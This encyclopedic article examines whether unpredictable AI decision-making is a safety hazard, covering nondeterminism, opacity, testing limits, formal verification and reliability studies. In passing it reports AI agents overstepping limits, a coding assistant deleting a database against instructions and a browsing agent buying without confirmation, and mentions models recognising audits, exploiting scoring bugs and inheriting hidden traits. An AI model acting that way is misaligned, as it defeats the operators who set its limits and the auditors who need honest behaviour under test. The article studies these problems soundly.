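# Unpredictable decision-making as a safety hazard, and the case for building AI free of bugs

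## What decision mechanisms, unpredictability and bugs are

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and what their builders can do about it. Proponents of one position in the field argue that unpredictability alone makes a decision-making system hazardous, and that the hazard is greatest in an early system on which engineers will build more capable ones. They therefore recommend that developers build AI without bugs and, where possible, use methods that prove a program correct.

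The strongest form of the first claim, published in the online magazine Mind Matters (2019), is that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI permanently impossible. People can only strive for safer AI, since they can still predict some things about the systems they design. A weaker form is that only the parts of a system that matter most need to be predictable. Either form is hard to assess until the terms are defined, because people use "unpredictable" and "bug" to mean several different things.

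### Mechanism, core, specification and bug

A decision mechanism is the part of a system that turns inputs into a choice. In a thermostat, it is one comparison between two temperatures. In a bank's loan software, it may be a few pages of written rules, and in a chess program, it may be a search through possible sequences of moves. In a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, it is a trained neural network. The network contains billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step, rather than a person writing them by hand, until the network predicts text well.

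An early AI system, or "proto-AI", is a system less capable than its builders aim for, whose code, weights, data or design they will carry into more capable successors. The term "proto-AI" has no settled source. The first claim depends on this inheritance, so a prototype that is discarded doesn't count as an early AI system, however strangely it behaves. Turing (1950) proposed something close to such a system. He suggested building a "child machine" with little mechanism in it, teaching it, seeing how well it learns, and then trying another design. The adult machine would keep the child's structure, including its faults.

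The AI core consists of the components whose failure would undo every other safeguard: the decision mechanism, the code that trains and runs it, and the underlying software, such as the operating system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of intelligent agents, made a similar distinction for a future AI that improves its own software. It argued that the AI's builders might accept occasional errors in the modules that recognise objects or produce speech, but would want strong assurance about its "core decision-making algorithms", including the module that approves changes to the program. A faulty approval module is more dangerous than a mispronounced word because it can let through a change that disables the next check.

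A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do that is exact enough to check. For example, "Never approve a loan larger than the price of the house" is a specification, but "Treat applicants fairly" only becomes one when somebody says which applicants to compare and how large a difference to tolerate. A bug is a departure from the specification caused by how people built the system.

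That definition excludes two kinds of mistake that Turing distinguished. An "error of functioning" occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault, such as a burnt-out valve, makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An "error of conclusion" occurs when a machine in working order outputs a false statement. This second kind of error is not necessarily a fault. Turing expected any machine that generalises from experience to be wrong occasionally, and a weather program whose specification requires eight correct forecasts in ten can meet it while being wrong one day in five. In a typical bug, the hardware correctly executes instructions that are themselves wrong.

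### Five kinds of unpredictability

We can write a system's choice as *y = f(u, r, h)*, where *u* is the user's request, *r* is the random numbers the program draws, *h* is every other circumstance that affects the computation, including its starting state, and *f* is the decision mechanism. The system is deterministic if the same *u*, *r* and *h* always give the same *y*. It is reproducible if a user who repeats *u* under ordinary conditions gets the same *y*, even though the user doesn't control *r* or *h*. Predicting *y* requires more than determinism or reproducibility, because someone has to work out the result, or at least something about it, in advance.

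Some programs use chance on purpose. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the software around it uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A chatbot therefore usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. The random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. Turing considered computers with an instruction for throwing a die, and noted that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of π.

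Even without random choice, answers may still vary because they depend on circumstances in hidden ways. Engineers can set a language model's "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token. Horace He did this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

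The main cause in such cases is the varying load on the server. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. The server is strictly deterministic, because the same full set of requests always gives the same outputs, but each user knows only their own request. When the test used batch-invariant arithmetic routines, in which a request's result does not depend on how many others the server processes with it, all 1,000 answers were the same.

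Sensitivity means that small differences grow, so that a tiny change of input flips the decision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that minor rounding differences in the first tokens of a model's reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and change how accurate the final answers are. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), language models assessed mortgage applications, and adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated a gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. Even details irrelevant to the decision can affect it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that models favour the candidate listed first, and that this effect is as large as any demographic effect it measured. An adversary can also search for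 such weak points. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a shape that, placed next to a pistol in a suitcase, keeps an airport scanner from recognising the pistol.

Turing thought that digital machines escape the sensitivity of the physical world, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. This is true of their switches, since a slight disturbance does not turn a 0 into a 1, but it is not necessarily true of their inputs. Two requests that differ by one word put the machine into two distinct states, and nothing about digital hardware ensures that the results will be similar.

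A mechanism is opaque when people can inspect every detail of it and still not be able to explain why it decides as it does. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 survey for MIRI, gives an extreme example. If engineers could build a complete emulation of a human brain using the neuroscience of the time, they could search all of it with software, but it would still be mostly a black box. A trained network is in much the same position. Anyone can inspect the weights of an open model, but they are a very long list of numbers that doesn't by itself explain the model's decisions.

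Lastly, a system can be unpredictable because it is better at its task than the person trying to predict it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its particular moves, although they had good reason to expect those moves would tend to win.

When a system behaves unexpectedly, an engineer can try holding the random seed fixed, replaying the run from a record, or reading the code and the weights. How much each one helps depends on what caused the behavior.

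| Source of unpredictability | Fixing the seed | Replaying the run | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate chance | Removes the variation between runs | Removes it if the record includes the seed | Shows where chance enters, not what it will produce |
| Hidden dependence on circumstances | No help | Removes it only if the replay restores the circumstances as well | Can show which circumstances matter, not their values on the day |
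| Sensitivity | No help | Repeats one decision; the neighbouring inputs stay unknown | Helps with short rules and visible thresholds, rarely with a network |
| Opacity | No help | Repeats the decision without the reason | No help: the reader already has every number |
| Superior skill | No help | Repeats a move after the fact | Shows the aim and the method, not the next move |

A fixed seed makes a system's decisions repeatable, which helps an investigator reconstruct an accident. It is little help to someone deciding whether to switch the system on, because that person needs to know about decisions the system has not made yet.

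A fully deterministic system can thus be unpredictable. In 1950, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Someone with the program's text could work out any reply by hand or by running a copy, since, as Turing stressed, one digital computer can mimic another if it has enough storage and speed. But a copy gives answers only for the inputs someone tries. Turing traced the belief that machines cannot surprise people to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

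### The preference for mechanisms that people can read

Before building a system, developers can reduce opacity by choosing a decision mechanism that people can follow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued for this with a hypothetical bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

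How much an auditor can then learn depends on the mechanism. If it is a complicated neural network, or the product of a genetic algorithm (a procedure that breeds programs by random variation and selection), it may be nearly impossible to learn why or even how it is judging applicants by race. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, so an auditor can follow the path that led to a rejection. An auditor can also read a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. With either one, the auditor might discover that the algorithm uses address information and penalizes applicants who were born or used to live in very poor areas.

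Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wanted algorithms with social functions to be predictable to the people they govern, which is different from being transparent to an auditor. They compared this predictability with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that binds judges to precedent. The principle lets people write contracts knowing how the courts will treat them, though an engineer may find it perverse to tie the future to the past when technology keeps improving.

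Parts of the story now have real counterparts, though they are less clear-cut. Unequal approval rates are weak evidence of bias by themselves. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that race-blind automated underwriting systems in the United States are less likely to approve minority applicants than white ones. But minority applicants also tend to have lower credit scores and more debt, and observable risk factors explain most of the gap in lenders' denial rates. The test with matched applicants gives better evidence, and researchers have since run it on language models.

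Bowen and colleagues gave eight 2024 and 2025 models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI real loan applications with the stated race and credit score varied. Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants for the same approval rate. The researchers used mortgages as a testbed and did not expect banks to use off-the-shelf models this way. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. Different models may explain some of the disagreement, but Vohra and Ravikiran put more weight on how auditors pose the question, which is a concern for anyone who relies on outside audits.

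The story's point about opacity has held up better than its point about outcomes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized model whose weights Google has made public, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that shared every credit-relevant feature but differed in racially associated names. The decisions showed no bias, but the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer inside the network. When the researchers fed that difference back in at sensitive middle layers, nearly all the decisions they were testing reversed. The effect was strong in one direction and weak in the other, and a second model favoured the opposite direction. The researchers then tried and failed to trace the difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into pieces that people may be able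 to name. With access to every weight, they could show that the information was there and could sway a decision, but they could not say what it consisted of.

Muehlhauser's survey quotes Margaret Boden, who asked in 1977 that programs be "intelligible and explicit", and reports the reasoning of engineers who build safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. External tests give some confidence in any system, but a system that people can inspect allows further checks. The methods that predict best, including neural networks, tend to be the hardest to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but limited in what they can do. The argument goes that reliability should come before capability where a wrong decision can't be repaired.

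He compared machine learning, evolutionary algorithms and logic-based systems. In a neural network, the behaviour is spread across weights that mean little to an observer. Evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant parts, and finding the part that produces the behaviour can be nearly impossible. In a logic-based system, people write the knowledge and the rules of reasoning as statements with exact meanings, so a reader can look for contradictions and follow each inference.

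Muehlhauser called this "one common view" but had doubts about it. A logic-based system with 200 rules might well be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was unsure how 100,000 rules would compare with 100,000 nodes. An auditor can at least query the large network for the probability of a given statement, which the rule system may not allow. But a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is no clearer than a large neural network. He also wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the quality of the interface people use to inspect it. These doubts seriously weaken the bank story as general advice, because its tree is small enough to read. With a tree of 100,000 branches, an auditor could still trace the path behind any single rejection but would not grasp how the whole tree treats applicants.

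### Testing and formal verification

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. The tester doesn't need to know the mechanism, so testing works on a neural network as well as on a rule book, and it finds many bugs with little effort. To show that none remain, a tester would have to try every input in every state, and there are too many. Turing's little program accepts about 10<sup>16</sup> different numbers; at two seconds each, trying them all would take over 600 million years. Air Force researchers quoted by MIRI also concluded that complete testing of autonomous aircraft becomes impossible as the aircraft respond to more of their surroundings, and that "safe" comes to mean that a system appears safe after a given amount of testing. A tester also has to assume that the system behaves under test as it will in use, but Vohra and Ravikiran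 found that language models nearly always recognise a transparent audit as an audit.

Formal verification replaces testing on a sample of cases with a proof. Engineers express the specification and a model of the system mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the model meets the specification in every case covered. For the rule about loans larger than the price of the house, the proof would show that every branch of the program that ends in approval first compares the two amounts correctly. This covers all applications, including ones nobody imagined. Muehlhauser considered the method best known for checking hardware, especially after a division bug cost the chip maker Intel $500 million. By 2013 engineers had also applied it to all or part of the software in flight controls, pacemakers, compilers and operating system kernels. A proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything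 it assumes without proving, such as the hardware, the proof checker and the specification itself. MIRI therefore counts proofs about an AI only as especially strong probabilistic evidence. The specification is also hardest to write for the systems that worry people most. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that any simple description of good behaviour exists for a general AI working in situations its engineers never envisioned. They argue that the engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, which takes different methods from "inspecting power plant software for bugs".

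## The argument that an unpredictable decision-maker is a hazard

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet, so whoever approves it has to forecast how it will behave in untested ones.
2. Unpredictability weakens that forecast.
3. Some wrong decisions are irreversible.
4. People who are subject to a system's decisions need to plan around them.
5. Builders carry the mechanisms of early systems into their successors, faults included.

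Simple statistics support the premise about testing. The weakest step is the claim that unpredictability leads to poor forecasts, because people can often forecast a system that errs by chance better than one that errs for a reason nobody has found.

### How much testing can establish

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the limits of foresight with a toaster. Its engineers design it around how bread reacts to the heating element, so it may catch fire if someone puts cloth in it. Engineers can list most of the things people do with toasters, but not the situations that a general-purpose AI system will meet. Whoever approves such a system has to judge it from the situations that testers tried.

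A rule from medical statistics shows how little a clean test record can establish. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%.

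The rule follows from the chance that all *n* trials succeed, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> if each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is almost exactly 3/*n*.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a target of less than one catastrophic error per billion hours in American aviation. If a regulator set a similar target for failures of an AI system, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that the system met it. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or ten thousand copies running together 34 years. A year without a failure in one copy would show only that it fails less than about once every four months.

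Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using a different method and a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. To distinguish the system with reasonable confidence from one ten times as likely to fail, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

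The 3/*n* rule assumes that the probability of failure stays constant, that trials are independent, that testers draw inputs from the same mix the system will receive in use, that they notice every failure, and that nobody changes the system meanwhile. Most of these assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. Users find new uses for them, and companies replace them every few months. Checking an agent's work can take longer than the work itself.

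Someone who wants a best estimate of the failure rate, rather than an upper limit, has to use knowledge beyond the test results. Bayesian statistics does this by combining the data with a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed beforehand. After 1,000 clean trials, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give expected failure rates of about 0.1% and 0.05%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting advice, and recommends using all the available information instead. With an AI system, the most useful information would be an understanding of how it decides, which testers of an opaque system lack.

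Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier NASA experiment to examine whether engineers could test less by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The trend also might not continue that far.

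They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Some AI systems also make few decisions, but an agent that needs a minute per test would raise the expected test time to about 800 years, not counting the time to check its answers.

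Other specialists put the limit in slightly different places. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), at a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. So testing can support a claim of one failure in a thousand decisions, and sometimes a much stronger one, but it can't by itself support the claims people would want to make about a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

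### Two systems that err equally often

Testers can extend their results to new cases by assuming that similar inputs give similar results, or by studying the mechanism to work out what it will do. The assumption is less reliable if the system is sensitive to irrelevant details, and testers can't study the mechanism if it is opaque. The premise that unpredictability weakens a forecast is therefore sound when the unpredictability comes from sensitivity or opacity, but less clearly so when it comes from chance.

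Two loan systems might each decide wrongly 1% of the time. The fixed-error system always errs on the same 1% of applications. Most conventional programs with a bug are like this. As Butler and Finelli pointed out, such a program is either correct or incorrect on a given input, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an irregular order. The random-error system has a 1% chance of erring on each application, whatever the application contains. Over a large number of ordinary applications, a bank would see about the same number of mistakes from either system.

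| Situation | Fixed-error system | Random-error system |
|---|---|---|
| One decision on an ordinary input | 1% wrong | 1% wrong |
| Majority of three runs on the same input | 1% wrong | 0.03% wrong |
| 100 different steps in a row, all correct | 37% | 37% |
| The same 100 steps again, after one faultless rehearsal | 100% | 37% |
| One decision, after testers find half the bad inputs and send them to a person | 0.5% wrong | Not possible: no input is worse than another |

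If each run is wrong independently with probability *p*, the majority answer of three runs is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01, this lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.0298%, a reduction by a factor of more than 30. When the fixed-error system is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer in all three runs, so taking the majority does not correct it.

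Voting works this well only if the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Three runs of one AI model have even more in common, because they use the same weights. If half of a system's 1% error rate came from errors that recur on every run and half from random ones, a majority of three would still be wrong about 0.51% of the time.

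Engineers can find fixed errors and guard against them more easily than random ones. With 300 test applications, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls in the bad 1%. The engineers can then repeat the failure as often as they like, look for what the bad applications share, and send all such applications to a person. A random error usually disappears when an engineer tries to reproduce it, since the next run is right 99 times in 100. But sending the bad applications to a person requires a way to recognise them. A simple rule will catch them if they all come from self-employed people, but if they are odd combinations of wording scattered among good applications, testers may find one example after another without being able to predict the next.

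Fixed errors also make the overall error rate harder to forecast. Suppose the system does fail on self-employed applicants and the bank starts advertising to them. The error rate might rise from 1% to 30% without any change in the software. The random-error system would stay at 1% whoever applied. Its next mistake is unpredictable, but the bank can predict the yearly number of mistakes quite accurately and set money aside for them, as an insurer does. This is a serious objection to the simple form of the premise, because the forecast that matters can be more accurate for a system that errs at random than for a deterministic one.

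The insurer's approach fails when a single mistake does too much damage. Rabanser and colleagues list recent incidents in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. A company can refund a purchase but can restore a deleted database only if someone kept a copy. An agent that takes 100 irreversible steps, with a 1% chance of error at each, completes all of them without an error only 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.366).

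A fixed-error system has the same 37% chance as a random-error system of completing 100 unrelated new steps, but the two differ when the job repeats. If a fixed-error system completes a rehearsal in a faithful copy of the real environment, it will complete the real job too, whereas a random-error system's successful rehearsal is almost no evidence of how the next run will go. The operator could still have the random-error system propose each step three times and act only on the majority. If errors are independent, that would raise its chance of completing all 100 steps from 37% to 97%, but it would take three times as much computation. The operator must be able to compare proposals before acting, so this doesn't work if the error lies in how the action turns out, or if each run takes a different route and there are no matching steps to compare.

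Random errors are therefore worse in long jobs where each action takes effect at once, such as an agent's changes to a live database, and in routine jobs that operators would otherwise approve after a trial run. Fixed errors are worse when one system serves many people, because every copy makes the same mistake. If one bank's software wrongly rejects an applicant, every other bank with the same software would reject them too, and applying again would not help. Fixed errors are also worse when someone is looking for weaknesses. A smuggler who finds a shape that hides a pistol from a fixed-error scanner can use it at every airport with that scanner, whereas a random-error scanner has no shape that it reliably misses. Random errors are also less harmful when a person asks for advice and can ask again before acting.

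### Measurements of current systems

Real AI systems make both kinds of error. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how often a model's results differ when it repeats the same task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model works as an airline's customer service agent and can issue refunds or cancel bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

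Each model attempted each task five times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for the task is (2*s* − 1)², which is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while a model with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04 over many runs. One failure in five attempts lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36.

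Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Overall reliability was an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Most models coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but rewording the instructions sharply reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA.

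Other results were more encouraging. Recent models broke far fewer of the customer service rules, and most of the violations were not severe. Their stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail. A supervisor needs that information to decide when to step in, and a model that succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence may still not provide it.

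Rabanser and colleagues conclude that fixed failures are far more manageable than random ones at the same accuracy. This is true when operators can identify the tasks an agent fails and keep it away from them, though the comparison leaves out the advantage that voting gives random failures. They also consider the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is never wrong is trivially consistent, but think current models are too far from that point for it to matter. A larger weakness is that the study used only twenty-six airline tasks, and five attempts can't distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that succeeds 99% of the time. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models don't allow this, so some of the variation may come from deliberate sampling.

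*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones using a standard statistical decomposition, error = bias² + variance. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, a model that always chooses B has bias, and a model that switches between A, B and D has variance. The paper's measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a fraction of total error. It is 0 when every mistake is consistent and 1 when every mistake is inconsistent.

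They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all from 2025, and generally took at least 30 samples for each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

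Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

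Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements give this only limited support. Error-incoherence is the random share of total error, so it can rise even as random error falls. If a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 and the random share rises from 50% to 80%, random error still falls from 5 to 1.6. The tasks also had well-defined right answers, and the researchers warn that consistent error could come to dominate as a model improves if developers train it on a badly chosen objective.

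In the same study, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias did not change, as in the example of the two loan systems. The researchers considered averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because an operator usually can't reset the world between attempts.

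METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also shows the gap between sometimes succeeding and usually succeeding. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, times human experts on over a hundred software tasks. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths of task, in expert time, that it is predicted to complete 50% and 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and that METR fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the task's length.

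In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a second-hand account from Blockchain.News, gives an 80% horizon of just over three hours. On these rough figures, tasks have to be about a fifth as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

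If the model made fatal mistakes at a constant random rate per hour, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, roughly five hours, and its 99% horizon would be only 14 minutes. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider, which suggests that the model finds some tasks harder than others of the same length, and so some of its failures are consistent. But the published horizons aren't enough to determine how many. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks of a given length has the same 50% horizon as one that solves each of them half the time, although an operator would need to supervise them quite differently.

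### Planning around a decision-maker

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's comparison with judges who follow precedent supports a separate reason for predictability, which would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. A family looking for a house needs some idea of whether the bank will lend to them. Many different lending rules might be acceptable, but people can only plan around one they can anticipate.

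Random variation interferes with this. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy and approves it three times. The customers it turns down can legitimately complain that others in identical circumstances got their money, even if the policy permitted either answer. The airline may also face legal claims. Repeatable execution would remove this particular unfairness.

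Courts rarely see the same case twice, so precedent is useful because judges treat similar cases similarly and publish the reasons that make them similar. A deterministic language model would not provide the same predictability, because it may still treat two nearly identical files differently. An applicant who has read a hundred earlier decisions can't safely infer the next. Even if each version of the model were perfectly repeatable, a person who planned around last year's version would have no assurance about this year's.

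If people know exactly which features lead to approval, some will produce those features without having the qualities the features are supposed to indicate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list both predictability and robustness against manipulation among their criteria, and the two can conflict. A tax authority publishes its tax rates but usually keeps secret how it selects returns for audit. The same division would make sense for AI systems. The people affected need to be able to predict how the rules apply to honest cases, but that doesn't require publishing every detail of how a system detects fraud.

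Unpredictability also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that officials often hide behind procedures that spread responsibility widely, and that an AI system could shield them from blame even better. If the system is unpredictable, the programmer, the operator and the official can all say truthfully that they did not foresee its decision. This strengthens the case for predictability in courts, lending and public benefits. It has little bearing on a chess program, or on any other system whose decisions don't affect other people.

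### What early systems pass on to later ones

The last premise matters most to the claim about early AI systems. If developers built every system from scratch, a fault in an early one would end when people stopped using that system, but the fault can last longer if later systems inherit it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the authors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without meaningful human involvement.

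These figures come from the company itself. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that the company acknowledges lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Engineers also still direct and review the work. More importantly, the figures show the opportunity for faults to spread, not how many do. When Claude writes a program that prepares training data, its successor may inherit the effects of a bug in that program, though not Claude's way of making decisions. The successor may also learn to exploit a bug in the code that scores its answers. Whether either happens depends on review, and if engineers spend the same total time reviewing eight times as much code, they spend an eighth as long on each line.

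Errors can pass more directly from one model to another through training data, because developers often train a new model partly on an older one's outputs. Training, like voting, averages out random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose developers used the two loan systems to label a million past applications. The random-error system would label similar applications correctly 99 times in 100, so a new model that learned the general pattern would largely ignore the mistakes. The fixed-error system would mislabel every application of the troublesome kind, so the new model would learn the mistake as part of the pattern.

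Removing visibly bad outputs from the data may not be enough. In 2025, researchers reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have no apparent connection with the trait, an effect they called "subliminal learning". The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point, so it is more relevant to successive versions from one developer than to models from rival companies.

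Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency stayed low through more than two years of new releases, which fits the idea that some faults persist. This doesn't establish that newer models inherited the weakness from older ones, because models built separately on the same general design could share it for that reason alone. The results also show that developers can reduce some faults, since rule violations fell sharply and confidence estimates improved over the same period.

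One might reply that early systems are the best place to have faults, since they are too weak to do much damage while people learn from them. Turing's plan for a child machine relies on this. The reply holds as long as developers find the faults before they build on them. Random errors tend to be noticed early, because anyone who repeats a request can see the answers differ. But a fixed error on a rare kind of input can go undetected in every test, look like predictable behaviour, and reach the next system through the training data. The inheritance premise is therefore a stronger reason to worry about hidden, consistent errors in an early system than about answers that vary between runs.

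## When unpredictability is harmless or useful

Some unpredictable systems do no harm, and others work better because nobody can predict them. Strong chess programs surprise their own programmers. A player who chooses at random gives an opponent no pattern to exploit, and a search program can use random changes to find better solutions. A society may be safer if its decision-makers don't all make the same mistakes. These are counterexamples to the claim that unpredictability alone makes a decision-maker hazardous, but each holds only under certain conditions.

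### A program that plays better than its programmers

To fix Deep Blue's moves in advance, its programmers would have had to store one for every position it might meet. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that there are far too many chess positions for this, and that a program that played its programmers' moves would play no better than they did. To build a program that could beat Garry Kasparov, the programmers had to give up predicting what it would do on a particular turn.

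Deep Blue's designers still had good evidence about the result. They had written the evaluation function, a formula that scores a position on about 8,000 features such as the safety of the king, so they knew what kind of position the search would favour. They also had test games. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the 1996 version lost to Kasparov 4–2. Before the 1997 rematch, a smaller version of the improved machine beat two grandmasters by 1.5–0.5 each, and the full machine then beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5. The test games mattered because, in both years, the design was strong evidence that Deep Blue would look for winning moves but much weaker evidence that those moves would be good enough to beat the world champion.

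Deep Blue's search was not repeatable, because differences in timing affected which of its roughly 500 processors did which job. Campbell and colleagues didn't consider this a major concern, although it made the system much harder to debug.

The general rule is called Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So people who design an agent stronger than themselves must approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky applies this to an agent that modifies its own code, so an early AI system that helped design its successor would face the same problem as Deep Blue's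 programmers.

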